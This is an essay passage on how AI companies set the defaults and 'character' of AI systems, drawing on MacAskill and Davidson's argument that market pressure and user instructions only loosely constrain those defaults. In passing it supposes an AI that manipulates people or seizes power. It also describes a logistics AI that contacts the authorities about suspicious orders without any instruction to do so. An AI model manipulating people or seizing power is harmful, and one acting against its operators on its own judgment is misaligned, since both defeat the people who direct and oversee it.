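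MacAskill thinks an AI should be some way from a pure tool like a hammer. He would rather it helped someone with a moral dilemma reflect on their values than worked out what they most want to hear, although he thinks it would be a mistake for it to promote a particular moral theory. He also takes the case for obedience seriously. An AI with no vision of a good world has no reason to seize power to bring one about, and if it ever did start manipulating people, nobody could mistake that for a virtue its developer had trained into it. But a model that has learned from the writing of people with goals may acquire some goal anyway, and training it to obey any order might teach it to imitate the kind of person who does. He regards the matter as an open empirical question.

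The hammer end of the spectrum, where the user determines everything the tool does, is harder to reach than this debate suggests. A developer can train a model to obey every order, but the model still has to decide whatever the order leaves open. For example, a perfectly obedient agent told to "sort something out for Marta" still has to choose a restaurant.

MacAskill worries about who sets the defaults. He expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems with a lot of discretion, and says that "a handful of AI companies" currently determine what that discretion is like. A default that matters little in one conversation can matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of them. This is another case in which a system's choices become more important without its discretion growing, since each user leaves it no more to decide than before.

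MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, consider the objection that companies have less freedom than this implies, because customers will abandon a model that behaves in ways they dislike and users can override its habits by telling it what to do. They accept that both pressures are real but argue that neither constrains companies tightly. Companies with very different cultures survive in the same market. Users often have no fully formed goal. Someone who asks an AI how to vote, for example, may have only weak opinions about the candidates and none about how to think the question through. Early products also influence what people expect of later ones, so companies partly shape their customers' tastes.

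Their examples include an AI that manages logistics for a large company and notices a pattern of orders for DNA samples and laboratory equipment, all going to one address. In one version it does its job and ignores the pattern, and in the other it contacts the authorities. Its instructions called for neither response. Market pressure probably didn't determine which response it gives, because such situations are too rare for customers to compare products on them.

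The same applies to much more ordinary choices. Competition corrects behaviour that customers notice, and instructions control behaviour that users think to mention. Both can fail to correct a default that leaves the contractors off the guest list, because Tom didn't mention them and the people who would have noticed were never invited.
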